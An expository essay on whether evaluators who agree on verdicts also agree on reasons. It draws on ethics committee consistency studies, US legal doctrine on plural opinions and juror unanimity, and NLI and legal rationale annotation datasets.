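The committees in both exercises knew that someone would compare their work, and they couldn't question the researchers. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, avoided both problems. With the Health Research Authority's help, they submitted the same application to 12 committees that had agreed to take part in a comparison but didn't know which application it would use. This was the blinded trial that Trace and Kolstoe later scored. Only 27 of the 88 invited committees had agreed, so the 12 may not be typical.

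The application concerned premature babies who need blood transfusions. Some doctors stop milk feeds during a transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is safer. The researchers proposed to assign babies to either practice at random and to use opt-out consent, enrolling every eligible baby unless a parent objected. When committees questioned opt-out consent, the researchers defended it and refused to change it, although they agreed to smaller requests.

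One committee rejected the application outright. The other eleven asked for written responses, after which nine approved it and two refused. All three refusals rested on opt-out consent. The letters show that these three committees did not fully agree, though they would have appeared to on a form that recorded only the main ground.

One of the three committees accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some studies, but not in this one. It worried that parents would take the arrangement to mean there was no risk. The second reasoned that the researchers should ask parents for consent because they had the opportunity to do so. The third did not recognize opt-out as consent and called it "recruitment without consent". It added that signed forms would protect the researchers if parents took action after a bad outcome. In an emergency trial with no time to ask anyone, the second committee's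 argument would no longer apply, but the third committee's main objection still would.

A fourth committee began with much the same complaint. It wrote that opting out did "not seem to be ethical", because there is always a subtle push towards taking part. It approved the trial after the researchers sent more data supporting the method. It would be hard to predict from a list of each committee's objections that this one would lead three committees to reject the trial but not the fourth.

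### How often do the verdicts match?

Most of this evidence comes from committees' decisions on a single study, and an unusually contentious study could make committees look erratic. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, compared decisions on 18 applications over a year. Three committees in one English region reviewed each application, but only the lead committee sent the applicants a letter. The other two treated the application like any other on their agenda, although members might sometimes have guessed it was a duplicate.

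All three committees gave the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications (61%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.286 because 42 of the 54 decisions were "provisional", as were 10 of the 11 unanimous results. Angell and colleagues counted the one favourable decision as provisional too, making 43 provisional decisions, nine unfavourable ones and two that declared an application outside the committee's remit. On this count, with three pairs of committees per application, 41 of the 54 pairs match.

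Observed agreement: 41/54 ≈ 0.76

Agreement expected by chance: (43/54)² + (9/54)² + (2/54)² ≈ 0.66

κ ≈ (0.76 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.29

The committees matched about three quarters of the time, but they would have matched about two thirds of the time by chance, given how often they answered "provisional". There were too few applications to tell how much they agreed beyond chance. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.06 to 0.73, which ranges from no better than chance to fairly good agreement. Kappa is also hard to interpret when one answer is so common, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge.

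A later analysis of the 54 decision letters, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), examined the committees' objections. Informed consent was the most common concern, followed by the design and conduct of the science. The letters varied in the ethical problems they raised and the remedies they recommended. Some committees that reached the same "provisional" decision may therefore have asked for quite different things.

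Verdicts diverged more in a recent Australian exercise. Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein (2025), in *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity*, asked review bodies to consider a mock request to reuse data from a trial on very premature babies in a study of their parents' quality of life. In one version, the parents had consented to future related research. In the other, the original consent form didn't mention future research, so the applicants asked the committee to waive consent. Of the six bodies that reviewed the first version, two approved it, two rejected it and two asked for revisions or more information. Of the 12 that reviewed the second, ten asked for revisions or more information and two rejected it.

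| Exercise | Opinions | Chance that two committees gave the same opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and Kolstoe, herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Trace and Kolstoe, sleep boxes | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Gale and colleagues, final decisions | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |
| Angell and colleagues, 18 applications | 43 provisional or favourable, 9 unfavourable, 2 outside remit | 76% |
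| Warren and colleagues, parents had consented to reuse | 2 approve, 2 reject, 2 revise | 20% |
| Warren and colleagues, consent form silent | 10 revise, 2 reject | 70% |

These percentages are not corrected for chance, and the 20% comes from only six committees. Participants in the Australian exercise also knew it was a comparison, and some seem to have treated it as a test of how many problems they could find. Even so, it is hard to argue that committees generally agree on the verdict and differ only in their reasons.

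Warren and colleagues also recorded whether each comment expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the application, which Trace and Kolstoe had not done. Eleven of 47 themes came up in at least half of the reviews, but reviewers disagreed on some of them. The application described the data as de-identified, meaning that nobody could trace it back to a family. In 35% of the comments on this point, reviewers accepted the description, and in another 35% they disputed it. One reviewer saw no way for researchers to go back to the original participants for consent, while another thought they could feasibly contact all of them. A count of shared themes would treat these opposing comments as agreement.

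The reviewers also misjudged how typical their decisions were. The body with the lowest consistency score, 0.17, was highly confident that others would reach the same decision. In *Same Data, Different Decisions*, an article from the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC), which supported the project, Warren said the aim was never to have every committee decide alike, because some decisions should reflect local circumstances. She thinks committees should share an understanding of the ethical framework and the law.

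### What a provisional opinion covers

A provisional opinion can mean "yes, once you correct the information sheet" or "no, unless you redesign the study". Similarly, if annotators could label the bank message "harmful unless changed", they might all choose that label while wanting different changes, because the label doesn't specify what has to change. One might want the bank's name removed, another the request for a passcode, and a third might want the sender to stop targeting elderly customers.

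In the trial with premature babies, some of the committees' first-round agreement was only agreement to postpone the decision. Eleven of the 12 committees asked for written responses in that round, so two picked at random would have matched 83% of the time. (Trace and Kolstoe count ten such requests, one approval and one refusal, which gives 68%.) By the final round, the chance of a match had fallen to 59%.

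This agreement may not all be an artefact, though. Nine of the eleven committees that asked for responses eventually gave approval, so in that trial a request for more information usually meant that the committee saw no fatal flaw. Trace and Kolstoe suggest that committees that can't talk to researchers prefer a provisional opinion to a favourable one because they often need more information first. If so, a provisional opinion is sometimes a sensible response to an incomplete application, and committees that all give one may well agree about what is missing.

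Researchers normally make the changes a committee asks for, which can make final verdicts look more alike than the committees' views are. Gale and colleagues kept opt-out consent despite objections because they wanted to see how committees would respond. If they had dropped it wherever a committee insisted, all three refusals might have become approvals, for a total of 12. But some committees would have approved a trial that enrolled babies by default, and others a trial that enrolled them only after a parent had signed a form.

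## When does the law require agreement on reasons?

An ethics committee's decision mostly affects the researchers who applied, but a court's decision also affects people in later cases. Judges in those cases can't work out how the decision applies from the verdict alone, so lawyers have had to decide how much agreement on reasons a decision needs. In the United States, they have developed separate rules for judges and jurors.

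### Agreement without a theory

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1994) argued that judges with very different values can decide cases together by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on who wins and on a narrow reason, and leave open the deeper theory that would justify that reason. For example, people can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and that it applies to a defendant called Jones without sharing a theory of criminal punishment.

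These judges share a reason as well as a verdict, but the annotators in the bank message example may not. They would probably all accept that nobody should trick a customer into revealing a passcode, and Sunstein might count that as a shared reason, but they gave three different answers on the form. Sunstein admits that no algorithm separates high-level reasons from low-level ones, and that the terms are comparative, like "big" and "old".

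Some of his own examples involve disagreement about fairly ordinary reasons. Judges who wanted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognized a constitutional right to abortion, could cite respect for precedent, women's equality or privacy. A judge could put any of these reasons in an opinion. The reasons would also lead to different results in later cases, since a judge who kept *Roe* only because it was precedent would have little reason to extend it.

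People can also agree on a principle but disagree about cases. Sunstein points out that most people think murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. The Belmont Report's three principles may have produced this kind of agreement.

John Rawls's overlapping consensus, the term that Benjamin applied to the National Commission, also concerns agreement on principles. Rawls asked how a free society could remain stable when its citizens had different religions and moral outlooks. He thought they could all endorse the same basic constitutional principles, each for their own reasons. In an example from Legal Theory Lexicon's *Overlapping Consensus & Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (2004), a guide for law students, Catholics reach those principles through natural law and secular humanists in another way. Sunstein was more interested in people who disagree about principles but agree about cases,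 so the Commission's agreement on detailed recommendations looks more like his idea than Rawls's.

Sunstein's most detailed example is another commission, the seven-member body that wrote sentencing guidelines for the US federal courts in the 1980s. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged it to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to crime rates. The commission started from the average sentences that judges had given in the past, and gave specific reasons where it departed from them. Stephen Breyer, a member who later joined the Supreme Court, explained that there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

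Relying on past sentences allowed the commission to write the guidelines, but Sunstein concedes that those sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, which the commission would have copied. Developers run the same risk when they train a model on whatever labels annotators usually give.

Sunstein claims seven benefits for such agreements. Some help people who have to keep working together. Judges can settle disputes without attacking each other's deepest commitments, and the losing side loses "a decision, but not the world". He also thinks any single theory of, say, free speech is likely to be too crude for all the values involved, and that leaving theory open lets the law change as moral views do. The remaining benefits are practical, because judges have little time and must treat many past decisions as fixed, and no single theory is likely to fit them all.

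Annotators are short of time too, and a single theory of harm could be as crude as a single theory of free speech.

### What the next court needs

Suppose a court has ruled that an employer may not fire someone for serving on a jury, and another employer then fires someone for refusing to lie under oath. To apply the first ruling to the second case, a judge needs a principle that explains the first, perhaps that employers can't require workers to break the law. Sunstein treats finding such a principle as a step in any legal analogy. He calls this reasoning a form of casuistry, but he accepts much of Beauchamp's objection to casuistry, that nobody can compare cases without knowing which features matter. If the judges in the first case had agreed only on the verdict, the second judge would have very little basis for applying their ruling to the new case.

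Bathaee (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, objects that Sunstein's modesty leaves the theorizing to later courts. A court's explanation of its decision binds later courts, and if it explains too little, the next court has to impose its own theory. Bathaee also argues that incompletely theorized agreements work only where judges respect precedent, and that precedent is weak when a country's highest court interprets its constitution. The Supreme Court's overruling of *Roe* in 2022 supports this.

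Bathaee's remedy is for courts to define their holdings, the parts of decisions that bind later courts, "with particularity". This is fairly close to Sunstein, who also wants judges to give narrow reasons. They differ mainly over how much a court should spell out now so that the next court doesn't have to guess.

### Six votes against the tariffs

The Supreme Court's nine Justices normally decide cases by majority vote, but a majority needs to agree only on the outcome. Justices who accept both the outcome and the reasoning join the opinion, while those who accept only the outcome "concur in the judgment", usually with a separate opinion. Justices can also join only some sections of an opinion, so a reader can often see exactly which reasons each of them accepted.

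The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is a recent example. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The tariffs had raised more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). In February, the Court ruled 6–3 that the law didn't authorize any tariffs.

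| Proposition | Justices who accepted it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA does not authorize tariffs | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | 6 |
| The wording of the law is a reason to think so | The same six | 6 |
| The major questions doctrine is another reason | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | 3 |
| The law's legislative history is another reason | Jackson | 1 |

The six agreed on several points about the wording. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, such as "investigate", "block" and "regulate", and doesn't mention tariffs or duties. The government couldn't name any other law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so if "regulate" meant "tax", part of the law would be unconstitutional.

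Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to give the president a power of great economic and political significance. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the Court did not need the doctrine because the ordinary tools for reading a statute were enough.

If the six justices had filled in a form that allowed only one main reason, Roberts's group might have written "major questions" and Kagan's group "the wording of the law". Their answers would then have been evenly split, even though all six had signed the section about the wording.

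Del Terzo (2026) explains in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that even the three justices who relied on the doctrine disagreed about its basis. Neil Gorsuch derives it from the Constitution, which gives the power to make laws to Congress. For him, it matters whether the president would have any power of his own over the subject if the statute didn't apply. Amy Coney Barrett sees the doctrine as part of the context in which a reasonable reader would understand a statute.

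This made no difference in the tariff case, but Del Terzo thinks it could matter in a dispute over export controls on advanced computer chips. Presidents have no power of their own to stop a private company selling civilian chips abroad, so on Gorsuch's approach Congress would have to authorize the controls clearly. Chips with military uses might be different, because the president commands the armed forces. Barrett would consider the statute's text, its history and the scale of the controls together, so her vote is harder to predict. So two Justices who agreed on the verdict and the doctrine behind it could disagree in a later case.

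Commentators already interpret the decision differently. The Regulatory Review describes the major questions doctrine as "more tenuous" after the ruling. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, counts how many Justices agree on individual propositions across all the opinions. It finds that at least five, and plausibly eight, treat the doctrine as a guide to the best reading of a statute and not as an extra hurdle for the president. Only six Justices voted against the tariffs, so any count of eight must include dissenters. People who disagree about a verdict can therefore still agree about one of the rules for reaching it.

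### The narrowest grounds

Six Justices endorsed the same argument about IEEPA's wording, so lower courts can treat that argument as the holding. Sometimes a majority supports a result, but no single reason for it has majority support. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the holding in such cases is the position of the Justices who supported the result "on the narrowest grounds".

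The defendants in *Marks* had transported obscene material before June 1973, when the Court adopted a new definition of obscenity that made convictions easier. They wanted the jury to apply an older test, under which a work was obscene only if it was "utterly without redeeming social value". That test came from a 1966 case about the novel *Fanny Hill*. No more than three Justices had ever accepted it at one time, so the appeals court concluded that it had never been the law.

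The Supreme Court disagreed. Of the Justices who had protected *Fanny Hill* in 1966, two thought the Constitution protected even obscene books, and another thought it protected everything except hard-core pornography. The three-Justice test protected the book on the narrowest grounds, so the Court held that it had been the law, even though only a third of the Justices had accepted it. The Court reversed the convictions because the jury should have used that test.

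The rule works best when one reason contains another. Anyone who thinks the Constitution protects all books must also think it protects books with some social value. But suppose Roberts's group had relied only on the major questions doctrine and Kagan's group only on the wording of the law. A judge could accept either argument and reject the other, so it would be hard to call either one narrower. The reasons for objecting to the bank message don't contain one another either. Someone can commit fraud without stealing credentials, or steal credentials without targeting old people, so the *Marks* rule couldn't produce a single gold reason from the pool's three answers.

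Even where the rule works, it is quite unlike the majority vote researchers use to choose highlighted words. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* (2026) points out that the controlling reason may not be the one with the most support. The aim is to find a reason that commits the Court to as little as possible beyond the result.

Lower courts have struggled to apply the instruction in *Marks*, which Williams, in the *Stanford Law Review*, calls "cryptic" and of little help to them. The Supreme Court has said the test is "more easily stated than applied". In 2018 it declined to revisit the rule in a case that had raised two questions about it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Justices clarify when prisoners can benefit from sentencing-guidelines changes*. Judges still have no reliable way to turn several reasons into one, even though their colleagues write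 out those reasons at length. Dataset designers face a harder task because they often have only a few highlighted words from each annotator.

### What twelve jurors must agree on

Criminal juries usually announce a verdict without giving reasons. American courts have still had to decide what jurors must agree on to convict, and the Supreme Court has reached different results in two cases.

In the first case, an Arizona jury convicted Edward Schad of murdering a 74-year-old man whose car and credit card Schad had been using. Prosecutors could prove first-degree murder by showing either that Schad had planned the killing or that he had killed the man during a robbery. The judge told the jurors to reach a unanimous verdict but didn't require them to agree on which had happened.

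In *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, but the majority did not fully agree on why jurors need not share a theory of the crime. Courts had long treated planned killings and killings during a robbery as alternative ways of committing one crime. Four Justices in the majority relied partly on this history and also thought a state could reasonably consider the two equally blameworthy. The fifth, Antonin Scalia, relied on the history and rejected the moral comparison.

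The four wrote, however, that a state could not charge someone with a single offence called "Crime" and convict them if some jurors found embezzlement, others reckless driving and others littering.

The second case, *Richardson v. United States* (1999), involved Eddie Richardson, who led a Chicago gang that sold drugs. Prosecutors charged him with running a continuing criminal enterprise, which under federal law requires a "continuing series of violations" of the drug laws. The trial judge told jurors that they had to agree that Richardson had committed at least three violations, but did not have to agree on which three. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that jurors must agree on the specific violations.

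Breyer, who wrote the opinion, distinguished the elements of a crime from the means of committing it. If robbery requires a threat of force, jurors must all agree that the defendant threatened force, but some can believe he used a knife and others a gun. Breyer treated each drug violation as an element, so jurors had to agree on which ones Richardson committed. Drug offences range from simple possession to large-scale trafficking, and he worried that without this requirement, a guilty verdict could hide wide disagreement about what Richardson had done. Jurors might also convict him because of his reputation. The dissenters thought the ruling would help leaders of drug operations too large for witnesses to remember individual deals.

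In both cases, the answer depended largely on how the law defined the crime. Similarly, the people who write an annotation policy's categories help decide whether two different reasons count as a disagreement. If a policy has one rule against deceiving people to get their money or passwords, "fraud" and "theft of credentials" look like two means of breaking it, and annotators can reasonably differ over which to write down. Under a policy with separate clauses, such as Anthropic's, they look more like the separate violations in *Richardson*. If a dataset records fraud, bullying and hate speech only as "harmful", that label is close to the offence called "Crime".

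Annotators are only partly like jurors. Jurors hear conflicting evidence and have to decide what happened, whereas every annotator reads the same bank message. Breyer's fear that a verdict could hide a dispute about the facts therefore applies less to annotators. They may disagree about which features of the message make it wrong, and in that respect they are more like the Justices in the tariff case than Richardson's jury.

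### Two lawyers, 76 allegations

Justices read one another's drafts before they publish, so their opinions don't show how far lawyers would agree if each worked alone. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested this with two experts in international human rights law and 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court decides whether a state has violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Many cases involve more than one article, so the dataset, called RAVE, has 76 pairs of a case and an article.

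For each pair, the two lawyers read the facts of the case, predicted whether the Court would find a violation, and highlighted the passages that supported their prediction. Cohen's kappa for the highlighted words averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. It was 0.4 or higher for only 13 of the 76 pairs.

A rough calculation shows what 0.24 means in practice. The average case was 2,764 words long. One lawyer highlighted 485 words on average and the other 373. If they had chosen words at random, they would both have marked about 65 of the same words (2,764 × 0.175 × 0.135). A kappa of 0.24 corresponds to about 150 shared words. That is more than twice what chance would give, but it still leaves most of each lawyer's highlights unmatched. (The calculation treats every case as average and ignores the researchers' exclusion of common words such as "the".)

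Xu and colleagues then looked for features of the cases that went with higher or lower agreement.

| Feature of the case or allegation | Mean kappa with it | Mean kappa without it |
|---|---|---|
| The Court's database had omitted the allegation | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| The allegation concerned Article 6, the right to a fair trial | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| The Court's judges had split over the outcome | 0.34 | 0.22 |
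| The Court had listed it as a "key case" | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Much of the disagreement seems to have come from missing context. The Court's database often recorded only an applicant's main complaint. The researchers added the secondary complaints by hand, but the lawyers still couldn't tell which complaints were the main ones, and said this affected how they read a case. Article 6 caused a similar problem because it has many parts. Lawyers could disagree about what to highlight simply because they understood the complaint differently. One who thought it was about delay might highlight dates, while one who thought it was about access to a lawyer might highlight a police interview.

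The higher agreement on cases that had divided the judges is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the law on those issues may have settled by the time the two lawyers read the cases. Perhaps cases that divide a court also tend to depend on a few obvious facts, though the study didn't test that.

Xu and colleagues also report that the lawyers agreed more on what to highlight when they predicted different outcomes (0.341) than when they predicted the same outcome (0.225). The lawyers suggested that they might have chosen the same facts and interpreted them differently. If so, this is the opposite of the bank message example, in which people share a verdict but choose different grounds.

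However, the paper's description of how this variable was coded contradicts the result. According to the description, pairs are coded 1 when the lawyers made the same prediction, and 0.341 is the average for pairs coded 1. Under that coding, the lawyers agreed more about the facts when they agreed about the outcome, as most people would expect. The variable's name, "DiffPred", and the lawyers' explanation fit the opposite, more surprising result. The difference is also statistically fragile (p = 0.038, in a study that ran seven such tests), so it is weak evidence for either reading. The effect of omitted allegations is far stronger.

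RAVE also gives a sense of what a good score would be, because it includes highlights from two lawyers, while most earlier datasets of this kind had highlights from only one expert. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two lawyers had a kappa of only 0.24 with each other. The language models that Xu and colleagues tested, all small by today's standards, had a kappa of 0.09 to 0.12 with the lawyers. Giving the models the text of the relevant article made them better at predicting outcomes but hardly changed how well their highlights matched the lawyers'.

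### Lawyers assess a machine's reasons

A lawyer can also judge a rationale without comparing it with a reference. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tried this with cases from the same court. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model from 2020, to predict whether the Court had found a violation. Two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, then picked out the passages that seemed to drive each prediction.

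One legal expert read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation and highlighted the passages that supported that result. A second expert saw only the highlights from the first expert and from both methods, ISR and MaRC, and judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. The second expert answered no to both questions for the ISR highlights in nine of the ten cases, and for the MaRC highlights in seven.

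Many of MaRC's highlights were fragments such as "stated that, based". The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages that told the story in order. The expert's highlights were shorter in total (3,959 tokens against 5,183), but Namazov and colleagues describe them as far more sufficient.

The passages MaRC highlighted did seem to affect the model's prediction. The model's confidence stayed fairly high when the researchers kept only those passages and fell sharply when they removed them. On both measures, MaRC beat every other method they tried, including choosing words at random, but it didn't come first in a further test that involved retraining the model. The highlights therefore scored well on faithfulness and badly on plausibility, so measuring how closely they resembled a lawyer's reasons would have revealed little about what drove the prediction.

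The study is small, and only one expert made the final assessments. Its findings also apply more to methods that extract words from a text than to current models, which can give explanations in full sentences. When a lawyer rejects "stated that, based" as a reason, we can't easily tell whether the model relied on the wrong facts or the method extracted only fragments of the right ones.

Four legal experts wrote the guidelines for the second expert. They went through twelve trial decisions, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines, partly to settle when a passage "supports" a conclusion. They had also planned to judge each highlighted passage separately, but dropped the idea because single passages revealed very little about the outcome, even though a set of passages could be informative as a whole. Measures that compare highlights word by word can't capture this, because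 a matching word counts the same whether or not the passages around it make an argument.

Namazov and colleagues also found that two earlier datasets from the Court recorded some verdicts wrongly, partly because their labels ignored the Court's reasons. One labelled 3,549 training cases as non-violations, but only 652 of them were cases where the Court had found no violation. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected the application without deciding whether the state had violated anyone's rights.

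## How can real conflict between reasons be told from a difference in emphasis?

Annotators can rarely endorse a reason that a colleague wrote, as Supreme Court Justices can. If one annotator writes "fraud" about the bank message and another writes "theft of credentials", the form doesn't show whether the first would also accept the second reason. She may have noticed both and picked one, or she may think that taking a passcode matters only because it leads to stolen money.

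Researchers have studied this most carefully in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. That task doesn't involve judging harm, so some of the results may not carry over, though the methods probably transfer better than the percentages. Annotators have no moral stake in whether a newspaper insert can cost $5, so they may accept each other's reasons more readily than people who disagree about slurs or privacy. The explanation categories also describe how an annotator reasoned, whereas harm categories such as fraud and breach of privacy describe what can be wrong with a request.

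### Eight kinds of explanation

Hong and colleagues measured how often annotators who chose the same label also reasoned alike, using eight categories of explanation from *LiTEx* (2025). Six cover explanations that rely only on the two sentences, and the other two cover those that bring in world knowledge.

| Category | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether both sentences refer to the same person or thing |
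| Syntactic | A change in sentence structure that keeps the meaning, such as active to passive |
| Semantic | The meanings of words, such as synonyms and opposites |
| Pragmatic | What a speaker implies or takes for granted |
| Absence of mention | Information that the first sentence neither supports nor contradicts |
| Logical structure conflict | Logical limits, such as "only", "none" or two properties that exclude each other |
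| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts, such as that fire is hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Customs and likely causes, such as what people wear to a funeral |

Two people who independently sorted 201 explanations into these categories agreed closely (kappa 0.862), but people whose explanations fall into different categories may still agree with each other. Under the definitions, "tall and short are not the same" is semantic, while an explanation that a man cannot be both at once is a logical conflict. Most people who wrote one would surely accept the other.

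Hong and colleagues reproduce a similar case. The first sentence gives a man's phone number with the area code 202, and the second gives it with 555. One annotator wrote that the two numbers don't match, and another wrote that the man can be reached at a different number. The first explanation was classified as logical conflict and the second as semantic, although the two annotators seem to have meant the same thing.

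Matching highlights can also mislead, because annotators may highlight the same words for different reasons. In an example from *LiTEx*, two explanations share the highlights "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One annotator reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

*LiTEx* sorted 1,002 items, of which 613 (61.2%) had explanations from more than one category. The share was 78% where the label was "supports" but 48% where it was "leaves open", probably because the one obvious reason to leave a question open is that the text doesn't answer it. "Safe" labels may also have less varied explanations, since an annotator who finds nothing wrong with a request has little else to write. But the people who wrote these explanations were justifying labels they had been given, so the 61.2% shows how often a label can be justified in more than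 one way, not why anyone chose it.

Two smaller datasets avoid this problem because annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves. LiveNLI has 122 items, each with explanations from at least ten crowdworkers. VariErr has 500 items and the same four annotators throughout.

### Agreement in two directions

Hong and colleagues' two kappas for these datasets are conditional. κ(reason | same label) measures agreement on reasons only for items where two annotators chose the same label, and κ(label | same reason) measures agreement on labels only for items where they gave the same kind of reason.

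An item from LiveNLI shows how real conflict between reasons can differ from a difference in emphasis. In the item's first sentence, an author starts with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency. In the second, the hunches weren't realistic.

| Annotator | Label | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves open | Absence of mention |
| 2 | Contradicts | Inferential knowledge |
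| 3 | Contradicts | Inferential knowledge |
| 4 | Contradicts | Absence of mention |

Four annotators make six pairs. Three pairs chose the same label, and one of those also gave the same kind of reason, so agreement on reasons among pairs with the same label is one third. Two pairs gave the same kind of reason, and one of those also chose the same label, so agreement on labels among pairs with the same kind of reason is one half. Neither figure is corrected for chance.

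Kappa was also higher in the second direction across each whole dataset. When all four annotators agreed on the label, pairs matched on the kind of reason 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. These figures fell to 50% and 54% when the labels split three ways.

Even the lower figures are well above chance. If annotators had picked categories at random, each at her own usual rates, pairs would have matched about 23% of the time in VariErr and 18% in LiveNLI. (The right baseline for people with the same label is somewhat higher, because some categories go mainly with one label.)

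This link between categories and labels also explains part of the gap between the two kappas. "Absence of mention" means that the first sentence neither supports nor contradicts the second, which is almost the definition of "leaves open". Two annotators who both give that reason have therefore nearly chosen the same label. The same would happen with harm categories, because an annotator who calls a request fraud has practically called it harmful.

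Hate speech annotators fit this pattern less closely. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain posts that annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

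Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this as a difference in thresholds, with annotators noticing the same insult but disagreeing about where offence becomes hatred. That fits the numbers, but people can highlight a slur for different reasons, and the researchers concede that three annotators per post are too few to rule out noise. They also looked only at posts where the labels already conflicted. Still, judging harm often means deciding how much is too much, and comparing the kinds of reason people give won't reveal a disagreement about that.

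### Would she accept a reason she didn't give?

An annotator who leaves out a reason may agree with it but have chosen another, may not have thought of it, or may think it doesn't matter. The simplest way to find out which is to show her the other reasons and ask.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for every item in their dataset. Their four annotators were students of computational linguistics and one of the researchers. In the first round, the annotators chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. (People wrote these explanations, though Hong and colleagues describe them as model-generated.) At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with no names attached. Each annotator judged whether each explanation made sense for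 its label, for a total of 7,732 judgments.

At least two of the three other annotators accepted 1,601 of the explanations, or 83%. On rereading, the people who had written the explanations accepted 1,712 of them, or 89%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first required acceptance by a majority of three people and the second by only one. But annotators didn't accept 11% of their own explanations, so many of the explanations that colleagues rejected were probably mistakes rather than clashes of views.

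In one VariErr item, the first sentence says that a group made little effort to convert local people or expand its territory, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The second says that the Jesuits helped with both. All four annotators explained why this was a contradiction. One mentioned only territory, while the other three also mentioned conversion. Each annotator accepted all of the others' explanations for this label, so they differed only in emphasis.

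On another item, the annotators split into two pairs, and neither pair accepted the other's reasons. The first sentence says that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the second says they will be delighted by it. Two annotators accepted only the explanation that savouring implies delight, while the other two accepted only the explanations that the students' delight was uncertain.

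Those annotators also disagreed about the label. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, which introduced LiveNLI, gives an example in which two annotators chose the same label, "contradicts", for conflicting reasons. A speaker complains of getting sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator reasoned that the speaker was sick of winter and not summer, which assumes that both sentences are about the same season. The other reasoned that someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer, which doesn't need that assumption.

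If the speaker had given no reason for disliking winter, the first annotator could still have objected, but the second would have had no basis for a judgment. They agreed because of a detail in the item, much as the annotator who objects to deception and the one who objects to financial loss agree about the bank message. LiveNLI had no acceptance round, so we don't know whether either would have accepted the other's reasoning.

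### How much does a yes or a no mean?

An explanation can make sense to someone who doesn't share it. One VariErr item says that Tommy brought a picture down with great force "on his head", without making clear whose head. The annotators wrote five explanations for three different labels. One annotator accepted all five explanations, while another rejected them all, including her own.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr judgments to separate the effect of the annotator judging an explanation from the effects of the item and of the person who wrote the explanation. They estimate that a typical annotator would accept a typical explanation, including her own, about 90% of the time. Their estimates imply that an annotator one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76%, and one who is one standard deviation more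 lenient about 97%. Who wrote the explanation made almost no difference. These numbers are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that a rejection is weak evidence of conflict when it comes from someone who rejects a quarter of all explanations.

Some pairs of annotators were also more likely to accept each other's explanations than their strictness would suggest. On the same kind of conversion, the acceptance rate is about 86% for a less compatible pair and 94% for a more compatible one. Two schools of thought could explain this pattern, but Chew and colleagues warn that a shared shortcut or the same training could also produce it. Their 16 pairings include four in which an annotator judged her own work, and these may account for some of the effect.

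The wording of the question matters too. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked whether an explanation made sense for a label, because they mainly wanted to separate mistakes from legitimate variation. For harm, annotators would answer yes to that question too easily. Someone who thinks deception is harmless unless it costs money can still agree that "it deceives her" makes sense as a reason for the label "harmful". It would be better to ask annotators whether they themselves count the deception against the request.

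How a project presents the reasons may also affect the answers. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) found that four language models rated their explanations as more valid when each was shown alone than when it was shown beside alternatives. If people do the same, they will accept more reasons when they see them one at a time. VariErr's annotators saw all the reasons for an item together.

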